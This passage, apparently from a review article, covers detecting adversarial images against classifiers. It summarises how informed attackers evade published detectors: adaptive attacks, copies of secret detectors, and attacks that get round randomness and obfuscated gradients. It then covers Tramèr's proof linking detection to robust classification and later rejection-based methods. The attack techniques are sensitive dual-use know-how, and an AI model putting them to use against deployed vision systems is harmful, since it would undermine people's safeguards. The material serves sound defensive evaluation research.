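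The third change deals with dependence between images. An attacker's several versions of one photograph resemble one another more than separate photographs would, and ordinary shuffling ignores this. Gao and colleagues use the wild bootstrap, which keeps the images in place and gives them random weights that preserve the dependence. With these changes, the test again distinguished adversarial sets from natural ones. This supports the view that attacks leave a statistical trace, at least in large groups of images.

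The verdict is much less useful to an operator who must decide about one image, because the test does not identify which images caused the batch to be flagged. It also reacts to any difference between the sets, including a new camera or an unusual proportion of cat images. Rejecting the whole batch discards every clean image in it, while splitting it into smaller batches and testing each one reduces the test's power.

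A passing batch is also weak evidence that any single image in it is clean, because clean images dilute the trace of adversarial ones. If a share π of the batch is adversarial, the discrepancy (the square root of the formula above) is π times that of a fully adversarial batch. With 5 adversarial images in every 100, the discrepancy is one-twentieth as large, and its square is 1/400 as large. Chance variation in the squared discrepancy shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images, so the operator would need batches about 400 times larger to detect the attack equally well. If 50 images are enough when all are adversarial, about 20,000 would be needed when one in twenty is. An attacker who needs only one success can send a single adversarial image among thousands of clean ones.

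## The case that an informed attacker can look normal

Most of the detection rates in the last two sections come from attacks that aimed only to change the classifier's label. An attacker who knows about the detector can aim at both, and look for an image that gets a wrong label and a normal score. The argument that such an attacker will usually succeed has four premises:

1. The detector's score depends on the image.
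2. The attacker can compute the score, or at least estimate it.
3. Some image within the budget gets both a wrong label and a normal score.
4. A search can find that image.

If the argument's premises hold, they hold whether the detector measures kernel density, dropout uncertainty or power draw. A better measurement will help only if it makes one of those premises false.

The first premise is hard to deny. The attacker changes only the image, so any signal a detector uses to tell an attack from normal use must vary with the image, as even a chip's power trace does.

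The third premise is plausible because the attacker has so many images to choose from. If the attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8/255, each value can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images. A detector with a false positive rate of 5 percent accepts 95 percent of ordinary photographs, and the attacker needs only one image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. But the number of candidates does not prove that such an image exists, so the premise needs evidence.

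### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors with their own attack. Because this attack sets no fixed limit on how much an image can change, a detector can help either by catching the altered images or by forcing the attacker to make changes large enough for people to see. The table gives the average L2 size of the change where they reported it, first without the detector and then with it.

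| What the detector uses | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Catches 98.5% (MNIST) | Always evades it; change rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| A second network that reads the image | 98% accurate (MNIST) | Always evades it; 2.05 to 2.31 |
| A second network that reads inner layers | Catches 81%, with 28% false positives (CIFAR-10) | Evades it; 0.169 to 0.227 |
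| Principal components of the pixels | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evades it |
| A classifier that sees only the main principal components | Not reported | Needs less change than against an ordinary image network (MNIST) |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage catches 62%, with 37% false positives (MNIST) | Not needed |
| Statistical test on a batch | Misses the attack | Not needed |
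| Kernel density | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evades it; 2.05 to 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Dropout uncertainty | Catches 75% (MNIST) and 95% (CIFAR-10) | Evades it 98% of the time; 2.05 to 3.68 (MNIST), about five times more (CIFAR-10) |
| Blurring | Undoes 80% of attacks that only just succeed | Evades it with no extra change |

The first row shows the sharpest contrast. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues retrained a classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial digits. It learned to recognize the attack's images when they weren't designed to evade detection, so it caught 98.5 percent of the unaware attacker's images but none of the fully informed attacker's. The informed attacker had to change each digit only 10 percent more than before.

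Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported even when the attacker didn't know they were there, largely because the designers had tested them on weaker attacks. The network that reads inner layers caught 99 percent of images from FGSM and JSMA, but against the stronger attack it caught 81 percent and wrongly flagged 28 percent of normal photographs. The detector based on principal components of inner layers runs each image through a series of checks and rejects it if it fails any of them. Its designers had reported that the first check caught 80 percent of L-BFGS attacks with no false positives. When Carlini and Wagner retrained the detector on their own attack, the full series rejected 92 percent of clean MNIST digits and 98 percent of clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

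Another detector relied on a property specific to the MNIST dataset. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the training images to those that vary least. Adversarial MNIST digits contained far more of the last patterns than normal digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the image. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels around the edge are nearly always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns mostly describe these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Ordinary attacks turn the border very slightly grey, but an attacker can leave it unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank border.

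Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10. In 80 percent of cases, the adversarial photograph had a higher density than the original, so the detector would have scored it as more normal, although the attacker had not tried to raise the density. An attack that pushes an image towards "dog" may well move it closer to typical dogs than many real photographs are to typical members of their own class.

The detectors that trained a second network on attack examples were among the easiest to evade. Kernel density and dropout uncertainty, which Carlini and Wagner tested with plain thresholds, made attackers increase the size of their changes the most. This is mildly encouraging for anomaly detection, although density had this effect only on MNIST. The average change there was 3.81, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 14 percent of its range, which people begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 photographs,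 the informed attacks remained invisible to people whichever detector they evaded.

### Matching the activations of another image

A defender might accept that the attacker controls the pixels but doubt that the attacker can therefore control the activations. If the activations reflect what a picture shows, an altered picture of a cat should never produce exactly the same activations as a picture of a dog, and the third premise would be false for any detector that uses activations.

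In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) tested how closely one image can imitate another inside a network. They took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and looked for a small change to the source that would bring its activations at a chosen layer as close as possible to the guide's. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The network usually mislabeled the altered image, although the search didn't aim for that. In tests on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95 cases it gave the guide's.

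At the last hidden layer, the change removed on average 88 percent of the distance between the source's activations and the guide's. The altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour, closer than any real photograph of the same class. The altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the network.

An altered image can be close to a normal one and still be an outlier, so Sabour and colleagues tested for this too. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the activations of real images around the guide and measured how probable the altered image was under it. They also measured the directions in which its neighbours lay, because a point away from the surface formed by normal images tends to have them all on one side. The altered images resembled the real ones around them on both tests. Images from an ordinary attack, made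 only to change the label, fitted the distribution of their neighbours poorly.

This comparison supports both sides. Ordinary attacks do leave a trace in the activations, as supporters of detection argue, but the trace is there because the attacker didn't try to avoid it.

The imitation was much weaker near the start of the network, where a search aimed at the second convolutional layer left about two-thirds of the distance to the guide. An image whose late layers match the guide's also keeps early layers that resemble the source's, the mismatch that detectors such as layer regression look for. Sabour and colleagues matched one layer at a time and did not test whether an image could keep all its layers consistent. The method also worked less well on handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, where it sometimes needed changes so large that the guide became faintly visible.

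### Keeping the detector secret

The second premise says that the attacker can compute or estimate the score. A defender can try to prevent this by keeping the detector's parameters private. Carlini and Wagner tested this with their partly informed attacker, who builds a copy of the detector. Images made to evade the copy usually evaded the original too:

| Detector | Attacks on the copy that also beat the original | With a larger change |
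|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | 98% | |
| Second network that reads inner layers | 84% | 98%, for 28% more change |
| Dropout uncertainty (MNIST) | 90% | 98%, for 15% more change |

For kernel density on MNIST, the attacker used only 5 percent of the training images, none of which the defender used, and succeeded without changing the images any more than a fully informed attacker needed to. A density estimate summarises what normal digits look like, and anyone with a few hundred digits can make a similar one. The same should apply to other anomaly detectors that learn only what is normal, because an attacker can learn that from other normal images.

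Attackers without full knowledge still had to change images more to fool the extra-class detector. They needed an average change of 5.3, more than twice the 2.26 needed with full knowledge and well above the level at which people start to notice. But attacks on an unprotected classifier with secret parameters already needed 5.1, so nearly all of the protection came from hiding the classifier's parameters, and the detector increased the required change by 4 percent.

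Knowing the detector's design and having similar training data helped these attackers a good deal, because attacks through a copy depend heavily on how similar the copy is to the original. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) write in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even the best of these attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. The evidence that secrecy doesn't protect a detector is therefore strong when the design is public, and weaker when the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

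### Adding randomness

A defender can also make the score unpredictable, so that an attacker who has all the parameters still cannot compute it in advance. Dropout uncertainty does this by switching off units in the network at random, and it was the most resistant of the ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed, and the detector still caught 60 percent of the images. They then searched for images that kept the wrong label whichever units were off, and 98 percent of these evaded the detector.

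On CIFAR-10 the average change rose about fivefold, to 1.1. Spread evenly, that would shift each colour value by about 5 of its 255 steps, which is still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten that was not completely broken. They explain that making an image that works against many random versions of a network is about as hard as making one that transfers to a network the attacker has never seen. Randomness therefore removes most of the advantage of knowing the parameters, but people already knew how to make images that transfer.

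The noise test of Roth and colleagues seemed to do better, with a detection rate of about 71 percent against an attack that allowed for the noise. Tramèr and colleagues retested it on CIFAR-10 with the same perturbation limit of 8/255 and reduced the detection rate to zero, below the rate at which the test flags normal images. The test catches two kinds of images that ordinary attacks produce. Some attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so their images sit unusually close to a class boundary and a little noise moves them back. Others keep going and produce images that the classifier labels with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial images that resembled normal ones in both their distance from the boundary and the classifier's confidence. The earlier attack had allowed for the noise but still produced images with unusually high confidence.

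Randomness can help an attacker who can try again. If a detector makes a fresh random draw at each attempt and catches a particular image 90 percent of the time, that image has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting through at least once in 20 attempts. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defence was so variable that it mislabelled some unaltered digits 5 to 10 percent of the time, and an attacker could beat it by submitting the same image repeatedly. Using more random samples per image makes the answer steadier but slower to compute.

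### Scores that gradients cannot follow

The fourth premise is that a search can find the image. Most searches follow gradients, but a detector that counts, rounds or sorts may have a gradient that is zero nearly everywhere or points in useless directions. The attacker then gets no guidance, even if a suitable image is very close.

Defensive distillation and many later defences accidentally blocked attacks by hiding the gradients used to find adversarial images, without removing the images themselves. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on such obfuscated gradients. Other researchers circumvented all seven.

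One defence in the study by Tramèr and colleagues kept only the largest activations in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. This deliberately made the output jump whenever a tiny change to the image altered which activations were largest. The defence's designers had reported 50.0 percent accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16 percent by estimating the output's general slope from many surrounding points, which showed them how to change the image despite the jumps. Adversarial training alone would have given much better protection.

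A detector by Shengyuan Hu and colleagues made an attacker's search harder by applying two tests that seemed to conflict. An image had to keep its label under random noise, which rules out images too close to a decision boundary. It also had to be easy to turn into an adversarial example, which rules out images too far from a boundary. The second test counts the steps an attack needs, and that count has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues expected no adversarial image to pass both tests. For every CIFAR-10 image they attacked, Tramèr and colleagues found an adversarial version that passed both, without using the gradient of either test. On ImageNet, their attack reduced accuracy to below 1 percent, also without any detections.

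These results show that a failed gradient attack is poor evidence that a detector has no weak spots, because the attack can also fail when the weak spots are hard to find. They don't establish that an attacker can search every such detection score.

### How to test a detector

Carlini and Wagner ended their evaluation with recommendations that most of the papers they studied had not followed. They recommended that researchers test detectors with a strong attack that takes many steps, rather than FGSM or JSMA alone, and show that an attacker who knows the detector cannot evade it. Researchers should also report how many attacks the detector catches at a stated false positive rate, preferably 1 percent, and test on more than MNIST. Finally, they should publish their code, which the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done.

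The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed such a test, and circumvented every one. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. The earlier tests were often weak because researchers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, or aimed at something only loosely related to beating the new one.

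Tramèr and colleagues therefore ask for more than the presence of an adaptive attack:

- The evaluation should concentrate on adaptive attacks. Results against unaware attackers are a sanity check and belong in an appendix.
- The attack should be as simple as possible, because it is hard to tell why a complicated one failed.
- A better result on whatever the attack optimises should always mean a better chance of beating the defence.
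- The attack should run until more steps and more starting points stop helping.
- An adaptive attack that does no better than an unaware one is a warning sign, since knowledge of the defence ought to help.

They also warn that passing any fixed set of attacks proves little, since someone can always build a weak defence that happens to stop those attacks. So they argued in 2020 that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. AutoAttack, the standard automatic test, only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely, and it cannot be applied directly to many detectors.

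By these standards, most of the detection rates in the last two sections are sanity checks, and later work gives little reason to expect similar rates in a full test. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks that evaded four more published detectors in 83 to 100 percent of attempts, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. The detectors' original evaluations had reported attack success rates of 13 percent or less. Breaking some defences no longer requires an expert. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a group of AI agents working without human help broke 37 percent of defences in their original research code and 87 percent of simplified teaching versions, and newer models can probably break more.

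### Detectors built with an informed attacker in mind

Some detectors keep part of their strength under these tests, and they give some evidence about when the third premise fails. *A Few Large Shifts* describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and detector, its robust accuracy was between 20.7 and 23.4 percent at a false positive rate of 5 percent. This is a useful scientific result, since an ordinary classifier keeps almost no accuracy, but the attacker still succeeds more than three times out of four.

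Adversarial training seems to give more protection. Tramèr and colleagues retested a defence that trains one detector per class on adversarial images. When these detectors checked the labels of an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 30 percent to 11 percent. When the detectors classified the images without that classifier, it fell from 55 to 37 percent. Running the attacks for longer and from more starting points lowered the figures by only about one more percentage point, so they are probably close to the true robustness. It is hard to make an adversarially trained network produce the activations of another class, so the attacker has fewer images that look normal. But 37 percent is less than adversarial training achieves without a detector.

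The newest example, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026), leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it, called a verifier, to correctly label images designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an image when the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. The threshold comes from clean images, but the verifier depends on attack examples, so it is not an anomaly detector.

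They tested it on CIFAR-10, on house numbers (SVHN) and on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Each attack had full knowledge of both networks, and the table shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, with the threshold set to reject about 5 percent of clean images:

| Images | L-infinity attacks, budget 8/255 | L2 attack, budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
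| SVHN | 56–57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% |

The L-infinity results were almost the same for three attacks, including two that were not used to train the verifier. Stopping over 40 percent of fully informed attacks is a much better result than those of the 2017 detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that most of the gain came from training against informed attacks, and that imitating normal activations during training mainly improved accuracy on clean images.

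The protection did not carry over to L2 changes on the two sets of small images. The verifier was trained only on L-infinity attacks, and an L2 budget of 3.0 allows much larger changes to a CIFAR-10 picture than the L-infinity budget does. On the larger STL-10 photographs, the same L2 budget is spread over more pixels, which may be why the attack did worse there.

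## What has been proved about detecting perturbed images

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that from any detector that withstands every change up to a given size, one can construct a classifier that gives the right label under every change up to half that size. This result applies to all such detectors, whereas beating one detector does not rule out a better one. Progress on robust classifiers has been slow, so very good detection results should arouse suspicion.

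The theorem uses a measure called robust accuracy with detection. This is the share of test images that a system labels correctly when clean, and either labels correctly or rejects under every change within the budget. Rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, so a detector can't score well by rejecting everything. The theorem covers written rules, learned rules and anomaly detectors, provided the verdict depends only on the image.

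Tramèr showed that a robust detector is equivalent to a classifier that is robust at half the perturbation budget, if computing time doesn't matter. On CIFAR-10, for example, 90 percent robust accuracy with detection at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 is equivalent to a classifier with 90 percent robust accuracy at 4/255. Most researchers would have doubted a report of such a classifier, because the best comparable one at the time reached about 79 percent, though the equivalent detection result sounds more plausible.

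### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector works up to distance ε, and a new image x̂ arrives that an attacker may have altered. The new classifier does the following:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

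To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust up to ε on an original image x, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label it gives is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.

If the detector rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first. By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

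d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector never accepts an image within ε of x and gives it a wrong label, so the label of x′ is also right. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean images, because it copies every label the detector gives.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the result is neither codeword, so the receiver knows there was an error. Choosing the nearest codeword corrects a single flip, for example by reading 010 as 000, but gives the wrong codeword after two flips. This code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to codewords and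 the attacker's change corresponds to noise.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, one can build a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector searches all images within ε/2 of its input. If the classifier labels any of them differently from the input, the detector rejects the input. Otherwise it outputs the input's label.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to x̂ and the detector accepts x̂. Then the classifier gives every image within ε/2 of x̂ the same label as x̂. The image halfway between x and x̂ is one of these, and it is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right. The classifier's label for x̂ is therefore right too.

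Unlike the first construction, this one rejects clean images near a class boundary, so the detector's accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. In July 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench had 75.28 percent robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6 percent clean accuracy. If the robust accuracy figure is exact, the construction would give a detector with at least 75.28 percent robust accuracy with detection at 16/255. But out of every 100 clean photographs, it would reject about 18 that the classifier had labelled correctly.

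Together, the two theorems show that letting a system reject images can at most double the size of the largest perturbation it withstands. This is a real advantage, but much smaller than many detection papers suggest.

### Why computing time matters less than data

Both constructions are far too slow to run. Even with a budget of 4/255, there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to search around a CIFAR-10 photograph. A gradient search is much faster, but with a neural network it may miss the required image.

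Tramèr argues that the theorem matters because its constructions need no additional training data. Unlimited computing power might be expected to produce a better classifier, but these constructions change only how a trained network is used, and evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. For one artificial task whose classes follow bell curves, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that greater robustness needs more data, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100 percent robust accuracy on the training images, but this is hard to carry over to new images, and it is unclear how a longer search when classifying an image would help.

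This part of the argument is a judgement about current methods and has not been proved. If someone found a way to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust, a detector that implied the existence of a slow but excellent classifier would be less surprising.

Because the constructions need no extra data, other limits on classifiers carry over to detectors. For some tasks, researchers have proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget. Detectors for those tasks have the same trade-off at twice that budget.

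### What fourteen detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers reported error rates instead of robust accuracy with detection, so he estimated a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + clean error).

The bound can understate robust accuracy because it can count the same image twice. Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19 percent of attacks with an L2 budget of 4, with a false positive rate of 20 percent and a clean error of 5 percent. These figures imply a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56 percent at a budget of 2, compared with 10 percent for the most robust known classifier.

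The table shows the results for seven detectors from earlier sections, with the best classifiers Tramèr could find for comparison:

| Detector | Images | Detection budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
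| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

The detector of Miller and colleagues had one of the largest gaps. Its results amount to 75 percent robust accuracy with detection at an L2 distance of 2.9. If this held against every attack, there would be a classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, which Miller and colleagues did not claim to have found. The best known classifier reached only 30 percent at that distance.

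Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a breakthrough of this kind, probably because the testing was weak. Most of the papers measured detection against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and Tramèr treated those rates as if they held against the worst possible attack. The theorem shows what would follow if they did, so it does not contradict a paper that only reports detecting attackers who are unaware of the detector.

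Even papers that use adaptive attacks can fail this check. Raghuram and colleagues used such attacks, and also reported that their MNIST detector missed at most 5 percent of attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace many of the digits with real ones from other classes, which no detector should reject.

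The check can reveal results that are too good to be true, but passing it does not confirm a result. Roth and colleagues' detector passed, with 66 percent against a limit of 79 percent, even though an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

Better classifiers have appeared since 2022, but most of the suspicious results that can be compared with them still look suspicious. Lee and colleagues' figures imply 81 percent robust accuracy at 10/255, while the July 2026 leader reaches 75.28 percent even at the smaller budget of 8/255. The figures for another detector in the survey imply 96 percent at 2/255, which is higher than the leader's accuracy on clean photographs. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for L2 uses a budget of 0.5, so it can't directly update the 30 percent figure at 1.45.

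Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks because they include a proof that no change within the budget can succeed. A certified CIFAR-10 classifier had 39 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, so by the theorem a detector should reach 39 percent at 8/255. Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues had built a certified detector that reached 37 percent. At twice these budgets, the figures were 33 percent for the classifier and 32 percent for the detector. The close match is encouraging, and the detector is fast enough to use. But Tramèr notes that the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because extra computation clearly can help with certification. Given unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget.

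### Detectors trained against informed attackers

Some newer detectors are trained on attacks that target both the detector and the classifier. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) presents one such method, RADAR, which leaves the classifier unchanged and applies adversarial training to a separate detector network. In each training round, an attack called orthogonal PGD alters a batch of images to fool both networks, and the detector learns to tell these images from clean ones. Orthogonal PGD works on one network at a time and removes from each step the part that would interfere with fooling the other.

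Before this training, the detectors had AUROCs of 1.00 against ordinary PGD and mostly near zero against orthogonal PGD. Afterwards, the CIFAR-10 detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.94. At an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and a false positive rate of 5 percent, attacks succeeded 0 to 6 percent of the time. The classifiers kept their clean accuracy of 92.4 to 94.2 percent.

These figures are detailed enough to use in Tramèr's bound. In the worst case, the clean error is 7.6 percent, the false positive rate is 5 percent and attacks succeed 6 percent of the time, which leaves 81 percent. In the best case, it leaves 89 percent. RADAR's results therefore imply classifiers with 81 to 89 percent robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 75.28 percent for the July 2026 leader. Such accuracy would be a major advance, achieved with ordinary networks and without robust training of the classifier.

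Lapid and colleagues' own results give a reason for doubt. Detection generally improved as the attacker's budget grew, and attacks succeeded up to 17 percent of the time across the budgets they tried. But an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can use every image available at a smaller budget, so a well-designed attack should never do worse with a larger one. The attacker's loss also stopped falling after a few steps, which Lapid and colleagues took as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the search had got stuck.

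The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, trained on a similar principle, let through about 57 percent of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, half of RADAR's perturbation budget. With a clean error of 7 percent and a false positive rate of 5.5 percent, Tramèr's bound implies a classifier with about 30 percent robust accuracy at 4/255. That accuracy is unremarkable, which makes the result easier to believe.

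In one test in *A Few Large Shifts*, adding a detector to an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy from 55.88 to 83.08 percent under an adaptive attack. The detector caught 73 percent of attacks overall. If it had also caught 73 percent of the attacks that fooled the classifier, robust accuracy would have been 88 percent, so the detector and classifier tended to fail on the same images.

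A figure of 83 percent at a budget of 8/255 would imply 83 percent robust accuracy at 4/255. That would have been a breakthrough by Tramèr's 2022 comparison, but it may not be now, because the current leader's robust accuracy at 4/255 must lie between its 75.28 percent at 8/255 and its 93.6 percent on clean images.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The size of a patch attack is usually the number of pixels in the one area it changes, which does not obey this inequality. If one image differs from x̂ by a patch in the top left corner and another by a patch in the bottom right, the two images differ from each other in both corners, and no single small patch can cover both. The theorem therefore does not limit patch detection, for which certified methods exist.

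Researchers have constructed artificial tasks where a robust classifier exists, but finding a fast one would require breaking standard cryptography. The theorem also leaves open whether such tasks could have a fast detector, because the classifier it builds from a detector would be slow.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study an attacker and a defender who both have limited computing resources. They prove that for classification, detecting an attack is still equivalent to mitigating it, which means answering correctly despite the attack. The equivalence fails for generative tasks, which have many correct outputs. Assuming that certain cryptographic tools exist, they construct a generative task where mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible.

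*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, the October 2026 revision of Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), proves, again under cryptographic assumptions, that a defence that computes more after it sees the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model the defender could publish. Tramèr's slow constructions also do their extra computation after the input arrives. The proof concerns generative tasks, so it does not overturn his judgement about image classifiers, but it shows that this kind of computation can sometimes improve robustness.

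The theorem also assumes an attacker who finds the worst change within the budget, which someone with less knowledge or freedom may miss. Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues studied attackers who can move an image's features only within a randomly chosen subspace. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports their result that every classifier that must always answer is provably vulnerable to these attackers, but one that may abstain, for example when the nearest known example is too far away, can overcome them. Against a weaker attacker, the option to reject can therefore be worth much more than a doubled budget.

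### When rejection has a cost

Robust accuracy with detection counts every rejection of an altered image as a success, however small the change. Chen and colleagues object that rejections can cause problems too. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to take over, so an attacker who can trigger rejections can disrupt the system without causing a wrong label.

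CCAT, a method that trains a classifier to have low confidence on adversarial images, is an extreme case. On MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.4, it had 75.5 percent robust accuracy with detection and rejected only 1.82 percent of clean digits. Yet for 99.3 percent of digits, a change of at most 0.02 could make it reject the image.

Chen and colleagues therefore give rejection a penalty that does not increase with the size of the change. A step penalty counts rejection as a full error if the change is at most a fraction α of the budget, and as no error if it is larger. Setting α to 0 gives roughly Tramèr's measure, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary robust accuracy. A ramp penalty instead falls gradually as the change grows, reaching zero at the full budget.

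They also generalise his second construction. Take a classifier and reject every image within δε of a class boundary, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. There are two ways for this system to fail:

- It rejects an image that the attacker moved by at most αε. The boundary must then be within (α + δ)ε of the original.
- It accepts an image with a wrong label that the attacker moved by at most ε. Every image within δε of the accepted one has the same wrong label, so the boundary must be within (1 − δ)ε of the original.

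In both cases, an attacker could have fooled the original classifier with a budget equal to the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε. The best choice of δ makes these equal, at (1 + α)ε/2. If rejecting an altered image never counts as an error, a system that withstands a budget of 8/255 needs an original classifier that is robust at 4/255. If the system must correctly label changes up to half the budget, the classifier needs to be robust at 6/255. If it must correctly label all changes within the budget, the classifier needs to be robust at the full 8/255, and rejection no longer helps.

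Chen and colleagues' practical version, CPR, uses PGD to check whether a boundary is nearby. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a step penalty for rejecting changes up to 5 percent of the budget, its error under an ensemble of adaptive attacks was 42.9 percent. The best earlier method had an error of 50.0 percent, and CCAT failed on every image. CPR's gain is modest, but it holds under a realistic penalty for rejection. On MNIST, CPR did worse than some earlier methods under one ramp penalty, because it often rejected images with larger changes that other methods could label correctly.

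### Learning from the suspicious images themselves

Tramèr's theorem concerns a detector fixed before the attack. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the learner see all the test images, without labels, before deciding which to reject. This allows a guarantee that holds for any test images, including ones that differ completely from the training data.

A simple case shows why the learner must be able to abstain and must see the test data. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the positive ones fill an unknown interval. If the training set has positive points at 4, 5 and 6 and negative ones at 1 and 9, one end of the interval must lie between 1 and 4 and the other between 6 and 9. The learner can abstain on points in those two gaps and make no mistakes elsewhere.

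If all the training points are negative, the interval could lie in any gap between them. Without test data, a learner can be sure of avoiding every mistake only by rejecting all the gaps. With test data, it can reject only the gaps that contain more than, say, ten test points and label everything else negative. The interval lies in a single gap, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other kinds of classifier:

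1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier of the same kind that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test examples.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test examples. (Here ε is an error rate, not a perturbation budget.)

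The method assumes that the true labelling is a classifier of this kind. The true labelling agrees with h on the training examples, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test examples, counting only those not yet rejected, the true labelling would be a candidate in step 2 and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, which makes it unlikely to reject many new examples from the same source.

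With n training examples and n test examples, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the test set and the share of normal examples that the algorithm would reject are both at most

ε = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that this kind of classifier can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and a δ of 0.01, the bound is about 7.6 percent. It holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training data, the true labelling, the classifier h and the algorithm.

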